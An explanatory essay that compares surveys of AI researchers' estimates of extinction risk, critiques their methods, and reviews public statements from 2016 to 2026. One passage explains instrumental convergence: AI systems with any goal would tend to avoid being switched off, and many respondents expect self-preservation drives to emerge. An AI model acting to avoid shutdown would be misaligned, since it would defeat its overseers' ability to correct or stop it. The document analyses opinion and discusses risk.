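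The question measures priorities, so this result is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%. Every researcher could put extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the greatest worry. Similarly, 86% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought that false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, far more than gave extinction a high probability.

The risks that worry experts most aren't always the ones their field rates as most severe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most over the following five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 for concern but twentieth for severity. The two rankings came from partly different people, since experts rated severity only for risks they specialised in.

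O'Donovan and colleagues go further and infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The 3% is weak support for that, because people can believe superintelligence is coming and still worry more about something else. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, so some of the 51% may have had something quite modest in mind.

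Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The published AI Impacts results show much disagreement, but the critics are right that respondents had to accept extinction as the topic before giving any view on it.

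Grace's criticisms are about the London survey's sample. She puts the response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey, and points out that the London team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias and excluded 20% of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started. Both figures for London are correct. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 began the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Counting only finished surveys, the response rate is about 5% for London and 14% for AI Impacts.

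The exclusions look less suspicious now that the 2026 paper explains that the team kept only people who had ticked a consent box. Grace had also called the choice of population opaque. According to the paper, the team selected at random from people who had written AI papers in an online archive, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields. This group is broader than the AI Impacts sample and may worry about different things. The low response rate remains a problem, especially as the team paid nobody to take part.

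### Which experts should count?

AI researchers know how AI works, but few have a record of predicting its effects on society. In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put the same questions to subject experts and to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a related question before a summit on existential risk. The table compares the median answers and includes one AI Impacts question for reference.

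| Group | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Conference authors | 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

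Only the first two rows concern exactly the same event, and the AI experts' median for it was eight times the superforecasters'. The size of the difference is uncertain because the tournament had few AI experts. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'.

The 25% is much harder to compare. It includes disempowerment, which one of the safety leaders considered a significant possibility while putting extinction below 10%. It also covers causes other than AI and dates from more than three years later. Above all, it comes from safety leaders, and people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it.

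A public event at Harvard University shows how far self-selection can raise the numbers. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience almost the same question that AI researchers had answered with a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who come to hear about existential risk are likely to be worried already.

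What researchers know about AI safety may also affect their answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who were least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether learning the arguments made the others more worried or worry led them to learn the arguments.

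Anyone who wants a forecast has to decide how much weight to give each group, and there is no good way to check that choice. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. The medians differ so much between groups and question wordings that none of them should be treated as a measurement of the risk. Grace herself calls the AI Impacts answers rough estimates and wants more dedicated analysis of the dangers.

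We can learn what AI researchers *think* without deciding who forecasts best. If superforecasters are right about 0.38%, researchers who answered 5% were mistaken, but they still held that opinion. Grace defends her surveys partly on this ground. She says people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that even unreliable guesses can show this assumption is wrong. Karanam makes a similar distinction about the London team's own results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that they are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk today, not for prediction.

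Opinion polls have to meet a different standard, which is that the right people answer and mean what they say. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, telling Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. His regret suggests that he didn't see the survey as a way to state what he believed, though it doesn't show whether his own estimate was high or low.

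## Did researchers dismiss the risk, or see it and stay quiet?

The median respondent in the AI Impacts surveys put the risk at 5%, which seems to conflict with the complaint that AI researchers dismissed it for decades. At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What anonymous estimates should look like | What else we should find |
|---|---|---|
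| Dismissal: researchers thought the risk negligible | Near zero | Similar statements in public |
| Silence: researchers were worried but kept it to themselves | Higher than their public statements suggest | Researchers who report holding back |
| Inattention: researchers had given the risk little thought | Non-trivial once somebody asks | Little familiarity with the arguments and little change in their work |

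Different researchers may fit different rows. A non-trivial anonymous estimate, such as 5%, is evidence that a researcher didn't dismiss the risk. But it doesn't show whether the researcher was worried and said nothing or had barely considered the matter, since either might give that answer.

### The 2016 poll on superintelligence

The best-known argument that researchers dismissed the risk is Oren Etzioni's. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had recognized for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that 80 fellows (41%) replied. Of these, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years,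 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

Etzioni combined the last two groups and argued that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5% of the fellows. His article appeared that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken the poll and ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni used that answer as evidence that he wasn't worried. Bostrom would have fallen into the same category, since he thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early.

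They were right about the inference. Suppose a fellow expected superintelligence in 2080 and gave it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. She would have ticked "more than 25 years" and seen almost no risk from superintelligence up to 2041, but a 10% risk in the long run. A distant date makes catastrophe less likely only if people use the extra time to make the technology safe, which requires someone to start the work. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this argument. The article predicted human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but still called for research to begin because it would probably take several decades.

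Answering "never" comes closer to dismissing the risk, as it did in the AI@50 votes. But even if all 20 fellows who gave that answer dismissed the risk, the other 60 could have held any view about it.

Dafoe and Russell's evidence is weaker than they made it sound. They pointed out that more than half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". A respondent could reach 15% with "on balance bad" alone, so the figure shows that most of these authors saw a real chance of harm, but not how many dismissed existential catastrophe.

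In his published response, Etzioni did not defend inferring researchers' views of the danger from their forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and otherwise wrote that "time will tell".

That fellow also called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" in the same remark, which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints. Another fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries. Fellows could have admitted fear anonymously, but the comments Etzioni printed express scorn and doubt. This suggests that senior researchers weren't seeing the risk and staying quiet, but the evidence is weak because Etzioni chose the comments and his question was about timing.

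### What leading researchers said in public

Some prominent researchers openly dismissed the worry. When Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued on social media about the dangers of AI in July 2017, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos took Zuckerberg's side. "Many of us have tried to educate him", he told Wired, referring to Musk. *The fearless side of the great debate* (2017), which quotes him, also counts most mainstream AI researchers as unworried. It cites Etzioni's article in support, although the poll in that article, less than a year old at the time, was about dates rather than danger.

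Other remarks from those years sound more dismissive than they are. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain and by then chief scientist at Baidu, as saying that most people he talked to didn't think "we're on the path to" sentience and consciousness. The argument for existential risk doesn't require a conscious machine, so a researcher could agree with Ng about sentience and still put the risk at 5%. Dafoe and Russell describe the danger as deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, when nobody may be able to undo the result.

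*AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists other researchers of similar standing who took the risk seriously. One was David McAllester, himself an AAAI fellow, who believed that machines would inevitably be able to design smarter versions of themselves. Anyone following the debate in 2016 could have found well-known researchers on both sides.

The anonymous answers suggest that the typical respondent did not dismiss the risk. In AI Impacts' first survey, run in 2016, the same year as Etzioni's poll, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The median was lower in 2019, at 2%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that only 12% of respondents in the 2016 survey wanted society to give less priority to research on minimising AI's risks, while four times as many wanted to give it more.

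Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave a non-zero probability to *both* extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. At most 36% can therefore have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the true share is lower if anyone gave a non-zero probability to extremely bad outcomes but not to extremely good ones. Some of the non-zero answers may have been tiny, but 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, so no more than 42% can have considered the risk negligible. A large minority could still have dismissed the risk, and Domingos may have spoken for them.

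### How much thought had they given it?

AI Impacts asked some respondents about a version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It gave them a summary of Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% ranked it among the most important in the field. A majority (57%) also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

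These two answers are roughly what we would expect if researchers were inattentive, seeing the point when someone shows it to them and then returning to their own research. But researchers could also have good reasons for giving both answers. They may think that the problem is important but that nobody can make much progress on it until the systems exist. "As valuable as other problems" also isn't a low rating when respondents have built their careers on those other problems. Respondents in later surveys rated both the importance of the problem and the value of working on it higher than respondents did in 2016.

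Answers to another question could be read as strong evidence that researchers dismissed the risk. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 people to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Only 17% thought that misunderstanding explained little or almost none of the concern.

Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind, which seems likely. The question didn't mention extinction or specify whose concerns it meant. Someone may well believe both that films have given the public a silly picture of AI and that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Even Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell agreed in 2016 that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

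Severin Field tested familiarity more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About 9% of them were safety researchers. He asked about terms including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. A system that runs a factory and a system that proves theorems would both fail if someone switched them off, so avoiding shutdown would serve both goals, even though nobody made survival a goal of either system. Many arguments for existential risk depend on this idea.

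Field writes in his abstract that 21% of experts had heard of the term, but his detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. By comparison, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

Researchers who don't know the term may still know the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of them must have met the argument under another name or worked it out for themselves.

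Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. He also had participants read a short passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or, for comparison, an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, reading one should have changed opinions more, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 participants reached that stage.

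About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract rounds this to 78%), while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a researcher who gives catastrophe a 3% chance could think that colleagues should take it seriously and that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

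Much of this is consistent with researchers paying little attention to the risk, and so are two survey results. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%, and only 3% of respondents in the London survey named existential risk without prompting. But some researchers probably thought about the risk and chose to give it low priority, and we can't tell from surveys of this kind how many did.

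### Reasons to keep quiet

Silence is the hardest explanation to test. None of these surveys reports how many researchers withhold their views, so we can only infer silence from the gap between anonymous answers and public statements. That gap is a poor measure, since a specialist in image recognition who has never mentioned extinction in public may simply never have been asked about it.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last.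 Twenty of the 25 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies, and researchers' accounts of why suggest that some academics dismissed the idea, some hadn't thought about it and some were afraid to discuss it. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem". Another PhD student warned that anyone who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company scientist had the impression that academics couldn't discuss the subject for fear of losing funding, whereas managers at the companies encouraged discussion.

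Only the last two remarks are about holding back opinions, and the one about funding comes from someone outside academia. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random and make no claim about the field as a whole. Some participants said that people who believe in rapid progress often leave universities for companies. This could make universities more sceptical without anyone there hiding an opinion.

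When they answer privately, conference authors, many of them academics, are fairly open to the idea that AI could greatly speed up technological progress. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research, progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "about even". If saying so publicly at a university can make someone look like a crackpot, some researchers have probably kept quiet. AI Impacts could test this by telling a random half of respondents that it would publish their answers under their names, then comparing the two halves, although many people would refuse to take part.

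### Speaking out, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 many leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it.

The statement came out between two AI Impacts surveys, and the mean probability that conference authors gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from the first survey to the second. The new openness therefore doesn't seem to reflect growing worry across the field. More likely, people who were already worried became more willing to say so, as we would expect if some of them had been holding back. This is a guess, because the signers and the survey respondents were different groups.

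By 2026 the most visible warnings came from inside the leading AI companies. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The text warns of AI advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control" it but does not mention extinction. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

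Two months later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". In posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears them express fear in private.

Several colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI saw many ways for AI to go badly but didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

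Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, describes Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% median that AI Impacts found in 2022 for extinction through loss of control. But Hubinger gave his figure for literal extinction within ten years, a much narrower event than the one in the survey question, so he is far more worried than the median conference author was.

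These laboratory employees are not a representative sample of the field, or even of their own companies, since employees who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post. Marks's remark about seniority doesn't apply to researchers in general, because the most experienced respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were, if anything, less worried than the rest.

Critics suspect a commercial motive, since talk of immense power may raise a company's valuation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's resignation makes that motive hard to believe in his case. It makes his account of his own fears credible, but his reports about executives are still second-hand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the forecast itself in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but he accepts that Coxon can probably testify to thinking that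 is common, though not universal, at the two companies.

Even if Coxon is right, he is describing senior people at two companies who soften a concern they have already made public. Amodei and Pachocki signed a warning about losing control of AI two months before Coxon resigned. His claim is little evidence of what a typical conference author thought in 2016.

Some researchers still openly dismiss the risk. In October 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).
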